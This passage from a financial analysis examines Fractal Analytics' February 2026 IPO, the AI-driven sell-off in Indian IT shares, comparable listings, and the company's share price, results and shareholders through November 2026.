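The fall reached India on 4 February. Sethuraman (2026), in *Worst week in 4 months*, reports the damage to the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten large Indian IT companies, and The Financial Express' *AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb* (2026) covers the following week. With figures from Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) and Angel One's *Nifty IT Index Crash* (2026), the index moved like this during Fractal's sale:

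| Period in 2026 | Change in Nifty IT | Stage of Fractal's IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | −5.9% | Price band announced |
| Week to 6 February | −6.4% | Anchor investors bid on the Friday |
| 12 February | about −6% | Shares allotted, the day after bidding closed |
| Week to 13 February | −8.2% | Public bidding from Monday to Wednesday |
| 1 to 24 February | −19% | Trading began on 16 February |

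Indian shares were generally doing well. The Nifty 50 rose by about 1.5% in the week to 6 February, helped by news of a trade deal with the United States. But investors were avoiding the sector in which most brokers placed Fractal.

The Indian crash probably came too late to affect the price band. Devdiscourse's *Fractal Analytics Sets Stage for IPO with Revised Offer* (2026) reported the band at 12.47 pm on 4 February, a few hours after trading opened, and the company and its banks are unlikely to have set it that morning. But they had been watching software shares fall abroad for at least a week. If Fractal still hoped for something like the July price after shrinking its offer, as Verma reported, the sell-off abroad is the most obvious possible reason it changed its mind.

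The fall in technology shares explains more or less of the markdown depending on which shares Fractal should have moved with. A 5.9% fall, like that of Indian IT shares on 4 February, would have taken Fractal's July price of ₹1,110 to about ₹1,045, which accounts for roughly 30% of the drop to ₹900. A 15% fall, like that of American software shares in January, would have taken it to about ₹944, which accounts for about 80%. Neither fall covers the whole period since July, so these are only rough limits.

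Fractal was also lucky with its timing. Bidding closed on 11 February, and Indian IT shares plunged again the next day. By 24 February, shares in Coforge, one of the companies analysts compared with Fractal, had fallen by nearly 25%. An offer two weeks later would probably have needed a lower price, or might have failed.

### Why fear of AI hurt a company that sells it

Investors sold these shares because they thought AI might do the companies' work. Until then, data and professional services firms had seemed to be among the main beneficiaries of AI. Both views can be reasonable, because a tool that makes a firm's staff more productive also lets its clients hire fewer of those staff.

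Suppose a client pays for ten of Fractal's analysts, and a new AI tool lets six people do the same work. If the contract is for staff time, Fractal's revenue from this client falls by 40% unless the client orders something else. If the contract is for finished work, Fractal keeps its fee and saves four salaries, at least until a competitor with the same tool offers a lower price. The client may also spend its savings on new AI projects, which Fractal could build. In February, investors mostly feared that AI would reduce Fractal's revenue.

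That fear had some basis, because about 60% of Fractal's revenue came from contracts for staff time, and data analysis was one of the tasks that Anthropic's plug-ins automated. An investor could pay less for Fractal because they understood AI very well.

Piyush Pandey of Centrum Broking told Reuters that investors had largely overreacted, since IT companies would still be needed, although with fewer staff. G Chokkalingam, founder of the research firm Equinomics, agreed but thought the sector's best years were over. Other industry experts told Rediff that the shares had been too expensive and were correcting. Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsights, a market research firm, said the Indian fall mirrored the American one, and pointed to the expected change of Federal Reserve chair and American employment data as well as Anthropic.

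Sat Duhra, a portfolio manager at Henderson Far East Income, came closest to Velamakanni's view. He said IT companies probably hadn't done a great job of explaining how they could turn AI into an opportunity. Like Velamakanni, he was complaining about communication, but he blamed the companies.

Some of the selling was also indiscriminate. Dave Harrison Smith of Bailard, an American asset manager, told Singh and Ahmed that investors had a "sell-everything mindset". Such investors don't separate the companies that AI will help from those it will hurt, and Fractal may have suffered as a result. This is probably the best version of the chief executive's argument. But the selling started in New York and London, where investors had plenty of AI companies to study, so it can't have come from a particularly Indian unfamiliarity with AI.

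### The Indian market for new shares

The IPO market was also weak, though for different reasons. Whalesbook's *India IPO Market Cools After Record 2025* counts only three IPOs on the main exchanges in January 2026, which raised ₹47.7 billion, down from ten that raised ₹218.6 billion in December. Fractal was seeking more than half as much as the three January IPOs raised in total.

Six other companies withdrew their draft prospectuses or let their IPO approvals lapse in December and January, according to Grover (2026), in *Equity listings run out of steam*. They included Inox Clean Energy, which had planned to raise ₹60 billion, about twice as much as Fractal. Individual investors left part of their quota unclaimed in 10 of the 18 IPOs between January and March, Outlook Money reports, so Fractal's barely filled retail portion was slightly better than typical.

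Investors had been getting choosier for months. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Bumper IPO Gains Shrink in India’s Record-Setting Primary Market* (2025) calculated that the median new share had gained 2.9% a month after listing, compared with 22% in 2024. About 40% of new shares were below their offer price. Companies that wanted a full price therefore faced buyers who had learned that new shares often fell.

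But investors still bid heavily for some offers. Bharat Coking Coal, a subsidiary of the state-owned miner Coal India, sold shares in January and attracted bids for 147 times the number on offer. The shares opened 95.7% above the offer price, according to Trendlyne's *Primary market stays busy with 12 companies set to go public*. Velamakanni could fairly answer that coal is easy for investors to understand. The offer was also smaller than Fractal's, at ₹10.7 billion.

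The market recovered later in the year. IPOs on the main exchanges raised ₹1.33 trillion between July and October, according to Business Today's *Jio, BCCL, Tempens, ESDS among top subscribed IPOs of 2026* (2026). The outlet's *IPO rush to continue in 2026* (2026) reports that October's total of ₹444.5 billion was a monthly record. Fractal's approval would have let it wait until at least August, so it had some choice about listing in a poor month.

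Even in that record October, investors rejected the offer price of some technology companies. Shares in Zetwerk, a contract manufacturer backed by the venture capital firms Peak XV and Accel, fell below their IPO price on the first day of trading, valuing the company at $2.7 billion, according to VCCircle's *Zetwerk slips below IPO price in debut, valued at $2.7 bn* (2026).

### Indian companies in similar businesses

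Three earlier Indian listings are closer to Fractal's. Latent View sells analytics, Capillary Technologies sells software by subscription, and Amagi Media Labs sells software for running television channels over the internet. The value at the offer price for Capillary and Amagi follows from their reported market values after listing:

| | Latent View | Capillary | Amagi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 23 November 2021 | 21 November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
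| Offer price | ₹197 | ₹577 | ₹361 |
| Value at that price | ₹39.0 billion | ₹45.8 billion | ₹78.1 billion |
| Times subscribed, total | 326 | 53 | 30 |
| Times subscribed, institutions | 145 | 57 | 34 |
| Times subscribed, retail | 119 | 16 | 9 |
| Opening price against offer price | +169% | −2.9% | −12% |
| Later on the first day | +142% | +5.2% (close) | about −3.6% |

Latent View is the most useful comparison of the three because its business is so similar to Fractal's. Finology's *Latent View Analytics Ltd. IPO* gives a P/E of 42 at the offer price, well below Fractal's 67. The offer was also about a fifth the size of Fractal's, which makes a high subscription easier to reach, but 326 times is still exceptionally high. Chittorgarh, an IPO data site, shows that wealthy individuals and companies bid for 851 times the shares reserved for them. Business Standard's *Latent View Analytics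 spurts on debut* reports that the shares opened at ₹530.

Probably not all of these bidders understood data analytics well, but they bid anyway, so unfamiliarity with a technical business didn't deter Indian investors in 2021. By around June 2026, Finology listed Latent View's share price at ₹193, slightly below the offer price. Investors who had bought at the opening price and held their shares had lost about 64%. If they misunderstood the company, the mistake led them to pay too much.

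Capillary listed less than three months before Fractal, in a market that had already cooled. Non-institutional investors bid for about 70 times the shares reserved for them, a higher multiple than institutions did, according to the broker 5paisa. Capillary's employees bid for 6.88 times their quota, while Fractal's employees bid for 0.65 times theirs. On the first day, Capillary's shares opened slightly below the issue price and closed 5% above it, according to Free Press Journal's *Capillary Technologies India's Shares End 5% Higher Against Issue Price Of ₹577*.

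Amagi's IPO is the closest to a controlled comparison with Fractal's. It finished taking bids on 16 January, less than four weeks before Fractal's did. Both companies are Indian and earn most of their money abroad, and existing customers of both had been spending at least 20% more each year. Their businesses and growth rates differed, according to The Daily Brief's *Inside Amagi Media Labs IPO*. About 76% of Amagi's revenue in FY25 came from its cloud software and the rest from selling advertising. Its revenue had grown by about 30% a year since FY23, compared with 18% for Fractal, and growth reached 34.6% in the first half of FY26.

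Amagi was less profitable, however. It lost money in FY25, so its price band notice could not give a P/E. It spent more than a quarter of its revenue on renting servers. Investors still accepted a price of 6.7 times its FY25 revenue, while Fractal was valued at 5.6 times revenue after its offer. Institutions bid for 34 times the shares reserved for them, according to Zerodha's *Amagi Media Labs IPO*.

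This fits the view that investors saw Fractal as an expensive services business, since they were more willing to pay for Amagi, which had faster growth and more product revenue. It also fits the bad-timing explanation, because investors bid for Amagi before the worst of the software sell-off. One comparison can't separate the two explanations, but it does weaken the argument that Indian investors avoid complicated technology companies, since Amagi's business of inserting advertisements into internet television is also hard to explain.

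Amagi's debut also shows that high subscription does not guarantee a first-day gain. Business Today (2026) reported that the shares opened at ₹317, and they recovered only to about ₹348, according to Multibagg's *Amagi Media Labs IPO lists 12% below issue price on debut*. About three weeks before Fractal took bids, investors had therefore seen an offer with ten times Fractal's demand lose money for its buyers. By around June, though, Amagi's shares had risen to ₹544, about 51% above the offer price, according to Motilal Oswal's *Amagi Media Labs LTD IPO*.

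### AI companies in Hong Kong and New York

Investors in Hong Kong were much keener on AI that January. Two Chinese companies that develop large language models, the technology behind chatbots, listed there within a day of each other:

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.2 | HK$165 |
| Value at that price | $6.55 billion | about $6.5 billion |
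| Value divided by 2025 revenue | more than 60 | about 80 |
| Times subscribed, international investors | 15.3 | 37 |
| Times subscribed, Hong Kong public | 1,159 | 1,837 |
| First-day gain | 13% | 109% |

Zhipu's offer price and value come from Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the sale. MiniMax's value is an estimate based on the market capitalisation that TechNode (2026) reported during the first day's trading. The first-day gains come from China Daily (2026) for Zhipu and RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) for MiniMax, and other outlets put them slightly lower. The Hong Kong public's bids look so large partly because only a small part of each offer was open to it. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* and *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* report the international figures, which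 are a fairer comparison for the 4.38 times that institutions bid in Fractal's public offer.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax seems to have listed below its private valuation. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* cites an estimate of $5.6 billion for Zhipu in July 2025, the same month as Fractal's secondary sale. Excluding the $560 million it raised in the IPO, Zhipu was worth about $6.0 billion at its IPO price, or 7% more than in July. MiniMax's IPO valuation was far above the $2.5 billion from an earlier funding round reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings*, but later private investors may have valued it at more than $2.5 billion.

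On these figures, Chinese AI companies were valued at more than ten times as much as Fractal per unit of revenue. This is weak evidence for Velamakanni's claim, because the businesses have little in common. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu's revenue rose by 132% in 2025, to 724 million yuan, and that it made an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan. *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (China Daily, 2026) reports that MiniMax's revenue rose by about 160%, to 539 million yuan, with an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion. Fractal was profitable and growing by about a fifth a year. Buyers in Hong Kong were betting on a small chance of enormous growth, which a services company can't offer.

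Zhipu and MiniMax also have different customers. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a reading of both prospectuses, infers that a significant part of Zhipu's revenue comes from the Chinese government and state-owned companies. State funds had also invested heavily in Zhipu. MiniMax has relied less on government money, serves 212 million users and earns more than 70% of its revenue outside China.

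Above all, Zhipu and MiniMax make AI models, the technology that frightened investors in software and services companies. In February, their position was like Anthropic's, while Fractal, like Thomson Reuters, was among the companies investors feared AI would hurt. An investor who thought AI models would soon do analysts' work could have bought MiniMax and avoided Fractal without contradiction.

Some institutions stayed out of Zhipu's Hong Kong IPO because of its price, according to Caixin Global (2026), so investors outside India also had doubts about AI companies' valuations. When the chip designer Biren gained 76% on its first day in Hong Kong on 2 January, Fortune (2026) attributed part of the excitement to China's support for its own technology companies.

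The prices have remained unstable. On 27 November 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax were both up more than 18% during the day, according to *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强* (2026), a Chinese market report from 每日经济新闻. Such large changes suggest that even investors with several AI companies to compare have not settled on how to value them.

Entrepreneur India notes that C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses, more than doubled on its first day of trading in New York in December 2020 and was briefly worth nearly $9 billion. By February 2026 it had lost more than 80% of that value and was worth about as much as Fractal. American investors had five years to learn about the company, and what they learned made them pay less for it. Educating investors, which Velamakanni thought the Indian market needed, doesn't necessarily raise a share price.

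### Indian demand for AI shares

Indian investors could look uninterested in AI for three reasons. They might have examined an AI company and found it too expensive. They might lack AI companies to buy. Or they might not understand AI well enough to judge. Velamakanni mentioned the last two together, but they should affect prices differently.

If many investors want an AI share and only one company offers it, scarcity should make them compete for it and push the price up. Scarcity lowers the price only if investors need other AI companies to compare it with before they will bid. Fractal had the advantage of being the first Indian pure-play AI company to list, but the bids show no sign that investors competed for its shares.

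Indian investors have shown more interest in AI elsewhere. When Anthropic listed in the United States in November 2026, its shares were among the most traded on INDmoney and Vested, two platforms that Indians use to buy American shares, according to Business Standard's *Indian investors show strong appetite for Anthropic's blockbuster IPO* (2026). So at least some Indians were willing to buy foreign shares to invest in an AI company, one whose products had set off the sharp fall in Indian IT shares nine months earlier.

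This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Indians who trade American shares are a small and probably unusual group, and the fund managers who mattered in Fractal's IPO may think differently. Anthropic was also exceptionally popular everywhere, and people can buy shares in a famous company without understanding much about what it does. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* (2026) reports that institutions bid for more than $500 billion of its shares, although the price then fell by nearly 15% in a day.

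Foreign investors' behaviour is harder to interpret. Foreign funds took about a third of the shares in Fractal's anchor round. EnterpriseAM's *Fractal Analytics drops 5% on debut, valued at INR 148.1 bn* reports that Gulf institutions stayed out of the round, and describes this as part of a lukewarm response to Indian AI companies. But Entrepreneur India names the Kuwait Investment Authority among the anchors, so the claim about Gulf institutions is at least partly wrong.

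The complaint that India has too few AI companies has better support. Jio Platforms, the telecoms and digital services company, made a strong debut in October 2026, but the New Indian Express editorial *Stellar Jio debut can't mask India's AI gaps* (2026) observed that global investors were already looking past it to Anthropic. The same month, Business Today's *AI push puts tech companies in IPO spotlight* (2026) described India's list of AI-related IPOs as still emerging. Its main example, Transline Technologies, sells AI surveillance and biometric systems and had only proposed to list.

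Investor demand for related businesses has been strong. ESDS, which runs data centres and cloud services, was one of the most heavily subscribed Indian IPOs of 2026. AI companies need more of the computing capacity it supplies as their products improve, so its investors had less reason to fear that better AI would replace what it sells. If Transline or another AI company lists on better terms than Fractal without having a stronger business, that would support Velamakanni's claim that the market needed examples to learn from.

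## The share price and results after listing

Fractal's shares began trading on 16 February 2026 at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) and at the offer price of ₹900 on the BSE, according to Outlook Business' *Fractal Analytics Shares Make Tepid Market Debut; Lists at 3% Discount*. They closed on the NSE at ₹847.15, 5.9% below the offer price. By the end of November they had fallen a little further, to ₹812.65, although Fractal's profits had risen by about two thirds.

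### The first day

Published figures for the first day's closing price differ. Upstox's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing Highlights* (2026) says the shares settled at ₹837.70, down 4.37%, but that percentage is correct only when measured from the ₹876 opening price. Trendlyne shows an exchange price of ₹847.15 at 3.31 pm, and the broker Groww lists the same figure as the previous close on the following day.

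The sellers received roughly ₹1.66 billion more than the shares were worth at the close, based on about 31.5 million shares, an IPO price of ₹900 and a closing price of ₹847.15. About ₹600 million of that went to the company and the rest to the shareholders who sold. Fractal's employees, who had paid ₹815 a share, were the only IPO buyers with a profit at the close, of about 4%.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice Velamakanni said the company had received, to leave money on the table. In his defence, the Nifty IT index fell by 8.2% in the week to 13 February, after the company had set the price. If Fractal's value fell by the same percentage, its shares would have been worth about ₹923 when the anchor investors paid ₹900. Even then, the discount would have been only 2.5%, less than the typical first-day gain on an Indian IPO that year.

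In a report on Zerodha's page, Reuters blamed the weak debut on the sell-off in software and data companies. Vipul Bhowar of Waterfield Advisors told Reuters that the listing had gone as expected, because fears of AI-driven disruption had already wiped out the premium in the unofficial market. The Nifty 50 was up 0.3% at the time, so investors weren't selling Indian shares in general.

### The price from February to November

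The table puts together prices from IIFL's *Fractal Analytics Ltd Historical Data* (2026), the Reuters notes on Zerodha's page and several brokers' price pages. Some are closing prices and others are from during the day:

| Date in 2026 | Price | Against ₹900 | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February, close | ₹847.15 | −5.9% | Sell-off in software and data shares |
| 17 February | ₹895 | −0.6% | PL Capital's "buy" rating |
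| Early March, low | ₹733.70 | −18.5% | None specific to Fractal |
| 6 March | ₹793 | −11.9% | First results since listing |
| 22 April, close | ₹905.30 | +0.6% | None |
| 7 May, close | ₹1,101.55 | +22.4% | None |
| 12 May | ₹1,097.55 | +22.0% | Profit doubled in the March quarter |
| 13 May, close | ₹935.45 | +3.9% | Revenue below forecasts, PL Capital's downgrade |
| 7 July | ₹850 | −5.6% | Finance chief's resignation |
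| 24 July | ₹795 | −11.7% | Lower profit than in the previous quarter |
| 23 October | ₹728.40 | −19.1% | None |
| 4 November | about ₹828 | −8% | September-quarter results |
| 30 November, close | ₹812.65 | −9.7% | None |

The spring rally is the hardest move to explain, because the shares rose 31% between 20 April and 7 May without any new results. Kotak Neo's *Fractal Analytics Ltd Climbs Past IPO Price After 8% Two-Day Rally* (2026) reports that they passed ₹900 on 22 April for the first time since listing, though IIFL's data show that they had briefly done so the day before.

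During that rally, Fractal's shares traded above the July 2025 price of ₹1,110 on 7, 8 and 12 May, reaching ₹1,118 on the NSE, but they didn't close above it on any of those days. An investor who had bought in July could have broken even only by selling during those brief periods, if they were free to sell.

The rally ended with the March-quarter results. The shares rose 3.6% on news that profit had doubled, but closed lower that day and fell another 9.5% the next. Nahar (2026), in *AI stock down 16% in 2 days*, reports the fall and PL Capital's downgrade of the stock over weak revenue.

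In July, the resignation of the finance chief, Ashwath Bhat, pushed the share price to its lowest since April. The price fell again after the June-quarter results. The broker Ambit Capital had issued a "sell" rating that week, partly because it expected AI to have a large effect and considered 37% of Fractal's business to be in sectors prone to disruption by generative AI.

The shares fell to their lowest price, ₹696.30, before 23 October, according to a price page from the broker Sharekhan. The head of the Cogentiq platform had resigned in September, but no report links this to the fall in the share price. On 4 November the shares rose about 13% on the September-quarter results, Moneycontrol (2026) reports.

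### When the early investors could sell

The anchor investors became free to sell their shares in two stages, half at a time. On 13 March, the last trading day before they could sell the first half, the price was ₹794.10, according to Choice's *Fractal Analytics share price chart* (2026). An anchor investor who sold at that price would have lost 12%.

The lock-in on the second half of the anchor investors' shares, about 6.9 million, ended on 13 May, the day of the 9.5% fall. Some anchors may have sold simply because they could, which makes the cause of the fall less certain. But they can't have sold most of these shares that week. IIFL's data show that buyers took delivery of 0.97 million shares that day and 2.4 million over the five trading days from 13 to 19 May. Even if every delivered share had come from the anchors, they would have sold only about a third of the 6.9 million.

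Indian rules also generally stop people who owned shares before an IPO from selling for six months after the allotment, in this case until about 12 August. Share.Market (2026) lists a market value of ₹142.2 billion for 11 August, which implies a share price of about ₹827. At that price, the July 2025 buyers' shares were worth a quarter less than they had paid.

### Results since the listing

Fractal has published four sets of quarterly results as a listed company. The figures come mainly from its own announcements: Fractal Analytics' *Newly Listed Fractal Crosses INR 1,001 m Net Income in Q3* (2026), Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Reports Profit Growth of 109% for Q4* (2026) and a Fractal Analytics (2026) presentation for the June quarter. The September figures are from Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026) and Investing.com's *Fractal Analytics Ltd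 (FRAL)*. The adjusted EBITDA margin leaves out some costs, so it flatters the company slightly:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Profit | Profit a year earlier | Adjusted EBITDA margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | ₹8.54 billion | 21% | ₹1.00 billion | ₹0.92 billion | 17.8% |
| January to March 2026 | ₹8.86 billion | 17% | ₹1.16 billion | ₹0.55 billion | 22% |
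| April to June 2026 | ₹9.13 billion | 20% | ₹0.72 billion | ₹0.38 billion | 17% |
| July to September 2026 | ₹9.57 billion | 19.8% | ₹0.79 billion | ₹0.33 billion | 16.2% |

In the September quarter, revenue was ₹956.5 crore, passing $100 million for the first time, and profit rose from ₹33.2 crore to ₹79.2 crore. But about half of the revenue growth came from the weaker rupee, which makes each dollar an American client pays worth more in Fractal's accounts. At constant exchange rates, revenue grew 10.3%. The June quarter was similar, with growth of 20% in rupees and 9% at constant rates, according to the *Fractal Q1 FY27 Earnings Call Transcript*.

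That growth is slow for a company whose shares had cost 67 times earnings. Before the IPO, Fractal had told bidders that its market was growing by 11% a year and that it was growing faster than the market. An investor who excluded the effect of exchange rates could reasonably doubt that Fractal was still outgrowing its market.

Growth also varied by industry. In the September quarter, revenue rose 79% from healthcare clients and 30% from banks and insurers, but only 11% from consumer goods and retail clients, the largest group. Revenue from technology, media and telecoms clients had fallen 19% in the year to the March quarter, but rose 6% from the June quarter to the September quarter.

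The profit growth should also be read with caution because it is measured against two weak quarters in 2025. Fractal's profit also depends on the results of an associate, a company it partly owns. In the June quarter, net income was ₹723 million including the associate's losses and ₹957 million excluding them. Morgan Stanley thought smaller losses at the associate and higher other income had supported the March-quarter profit.

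Software has become slightly more important to Fractal. Products, including Cogentiq, provided 4% of revenue in the September quarter, and product sales were running at more than ₹1.5 billion a year, up 39%. Fractal aims to reach $100 million a year within 12 quarters, about six times the current rate. Velamakanni told Business Standard in *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026) that he saw the beginnings of a "hockey stick", or sudden steep rise. At 39% a year, product sales would grow to only about 2.7 times their current level in three years, so growth would have to speed up sharply to meet the target, which hasn't happened yet.

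He was also counting on larger contracts. The number of clients generating more than $20 million in annual revenue had risen from four to six, and clients were offering work that would last for months or years. Fractal was adding capacity for an increase in demand it expected in FY28, which would help explain why its margin had narrowed since March.

### How much of the price change came from earnings

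Any change in a share price can be split between earnings per share and the multiple. When IPO investors bid, the latest four quarters of published results ran from October 2024 to September 2025. Profit for that period was ₹2.19 billion, or ₹12.71 for each of the 172.0 million shares that existed after the offer. For the four quarters to September 2026 it was ₹3.67 billion, or ₹21.07 for each of about 174.4 million shares. (The extra shares went to employees who used their options.)

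| | IPO, February 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | ₹12.71 | ₹21.07 | 1.657 |
| Multiple | 70.8 | 38.6 | 0.545 |
| Share price | ₹900 | ₹812.65 | 0.903 |

Earnings per share rose 66%, but the price-to-earnings multiple fell 46%, so the share price fell 9.7% (1.657 × 0.545 = 0.903). The rise in earnings alone would have lifted the price to about ₹1,490, and the fall in the multiple alone would have cut it to about ₹490.

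This is the opposite of the rising multiple that Velamakanni's explanation predicts.

The 46% exaggerates how far investors' opinion fell, though. A high multiple on past profits usually means that investors expect profits to grow, and as the growth arrives the multiple falls even if nobody changes their mind. Earnings for FY26 were ₹17.19 a diluted share for the whole group, according to Upstox's *FRACTAL ANALYTICS LIMITED Share Price* (2026), so IPO buyers had paid about 52 times the profit of the year then in progress. (The often-quoted figure of ₹10.97, which gives a multiple of 82, covers only the parent company without its subsidiaries.)

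If the IPO investors had expected exactly the profits that Fractal went on to earn, and wanted a return of 12% a year, the price should have risen to about ₹985 by the end of November, or 47 times the latest earnings. The actual multiple was 39, about 17% lower. On these rough assumptions, most of the fall in the multiple came from profit growth that investors had already expected, and the rest came from investors placing a lower value on the company.

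The multiple rose for a while, reaching 84 times Fractal's latest published earnings at the highest close in May, about the same as the July buyers had paid on FY25 earnings. Results had barely changed since February, so investors were paying more for the same profit, which is consistent with Velamakanni's explanation. But the March-quarter results raised the earnings figure while the price fell, and by 13 May, within a week of the results, the multiple was down to 56. If investors had learned something about AI in April, any effect on the multiple was brief.

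On 4 November, by contrast, the shares rose about 13%, and the new results raised earnings over the latest four quarters by 14%. The shares still traded at about 40 times earnings, so the rise reflected higher profits rather than a more generous view of the company.

### Comparison with other Indian IT shares

Part of the early decline was common to the sector. The Nifty IT index fell about another 6% between 13 and 24 February. Fractal fell more, losing 13% between its first close and its low in early March, although the periods don't match exactly.

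For the longer period, the multiples of individual companies are more useful, because they show whether investors became less willing to pay for IT profits in general. Upstox's figures for 23 November can be set beside the February ones that PL Capital used:

| Company | P/E, February 2026 | P/E, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coforge | 47 | 44 |
| Persistent Systems | 60 | 56 |
| Mphasis | 28 | 23 |
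| Average of the three | 45 | 41 |
| Fractal | 71 | 39 |

The average multiple of the three IT companies fell by about 8%, while Fractal's fell by almost half. In February, investors paid about 60% more for a rupee of Fractal's profit than for a rupee of the IT companies' profit. By November they paid slightly less, so the premium for being an AI company had disappeared. Some of the larger fall in Fractal's multiple reflects its faster profit growth.

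Under the bad-timing explanation, Fractal should recover when the sector does. That recovery may still come. Business Today's *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech, Wipro, Coforge, Mphasis, Persistent Systems shares* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Japanese bank Nomura found the sector's valuations attractive and expected revenue growth to improve over the next 12 to 18 months. But a bad February alone can't explain why Fractal's multiple kept falling relative to those of these companies until November.

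### Who bought and who sold

Retail investors were the first to reduce their holdings. Kotak Neo reports that they held 13.9 million shares, or 8.08% of the company, on the day of listing, and 12.0 million, or 6.98%, by the end of March. Many of the sellers may have owned their shares since before the IPO, because retail bidders received only about 3.1 million shares in it. Sellers who had bought in the IPO almost certainly made a loss, because the price stayed below ₹900 throughout that period, apart from the opening trades on the BSE.

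Groww's figures for the time of listing and Upstox's for September show the wider changes. The last column allows for the roughly 1.65 million shares that Fractal issued to employees in between:

| Holder | At listing | End of September 2026 | Approximate change in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign institutions | 40.62% | 40.22% | None |
| Retail and other | 29.58% | 29.67% | +0.6 million |
| Promoters | 16.97% | 16.81% | None |
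| Mutual funds | 6.89% | 7.85% | +1.8 million |
| Other Indian institutions | 5.94% | 5.45% | −0.8 million |

Mutual funds were the main buyers. At listing they held almost exactly what they had bought in the IPO, and they later increased that stake by about 15%. They seem to have bought most of the extra shares between July and September, because Share.Market's August figures imply that they held no more than about 7% of the company. The shares mostly traded below the IPO price in those months, so the funds probably thought they had become good value.

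Indian fund managers who had studied Fractal for several months bought more of it, which fits Velamakanni's view a little better than the share price does. But they bought only about 1% of the company, at a lower multiple than they had paid in February. They may have understood the company all along and waited for a better price.

The foreign ownership figure is weak evidence of what foreign stock-market investors thought, because it appears to include TPG and Apax, which together still owned about 35% of Fractal after the IPO. The number of foreign-held shares hardly changed, so the two firms probably hadn't sold much by the end of September, although the six-month restriction on selling had ended in August. The founders don't seem to have sold any shares, as their percentage fell only because the company issued new ones.

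### What ten months of prices cannot settle

TPG's and Apax's stakes may be holding down the share price. Private equity firms eventually sell, so a buyer who expects 60 million shares to reach the market has reason to wait, however well they understand AI. The trading data so far are not enough to distinguish this effect from that of doubts about the business.

The fall in Fractal's valuation multiple does not show whether investors understood AI. The multiple could have fallen because investors learned that Fractal was mostly a services company, or because they still misunderstood AI and had become more afraid of it. Ambit's reasoning suggests that at least some sceptics were informed.

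The claim that investors lack companies to compare Fractal with is also largely untested. If it is correct, the price should become steadier as more Indian AI companies list, but few have. Fractal's highest price since listing is 61% above its lowest, a wide range for a profitable company with long-standing clients. But new shares often swing widely, and technology shares had an unusually turbulent year.

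Fractal's forecast is a better test. If the demand it expects in FY28 arrives and product sales grow towards $100 million a year, investors who valued it as an IT services company in 2026 will have been wrong about its prospects. Velamakanni would then have been right that the shares were cheap. That would not prove that investors had misunderstood AI, because they could have understood the technology but misjudged how quickly Fractal's clients would pay for it.
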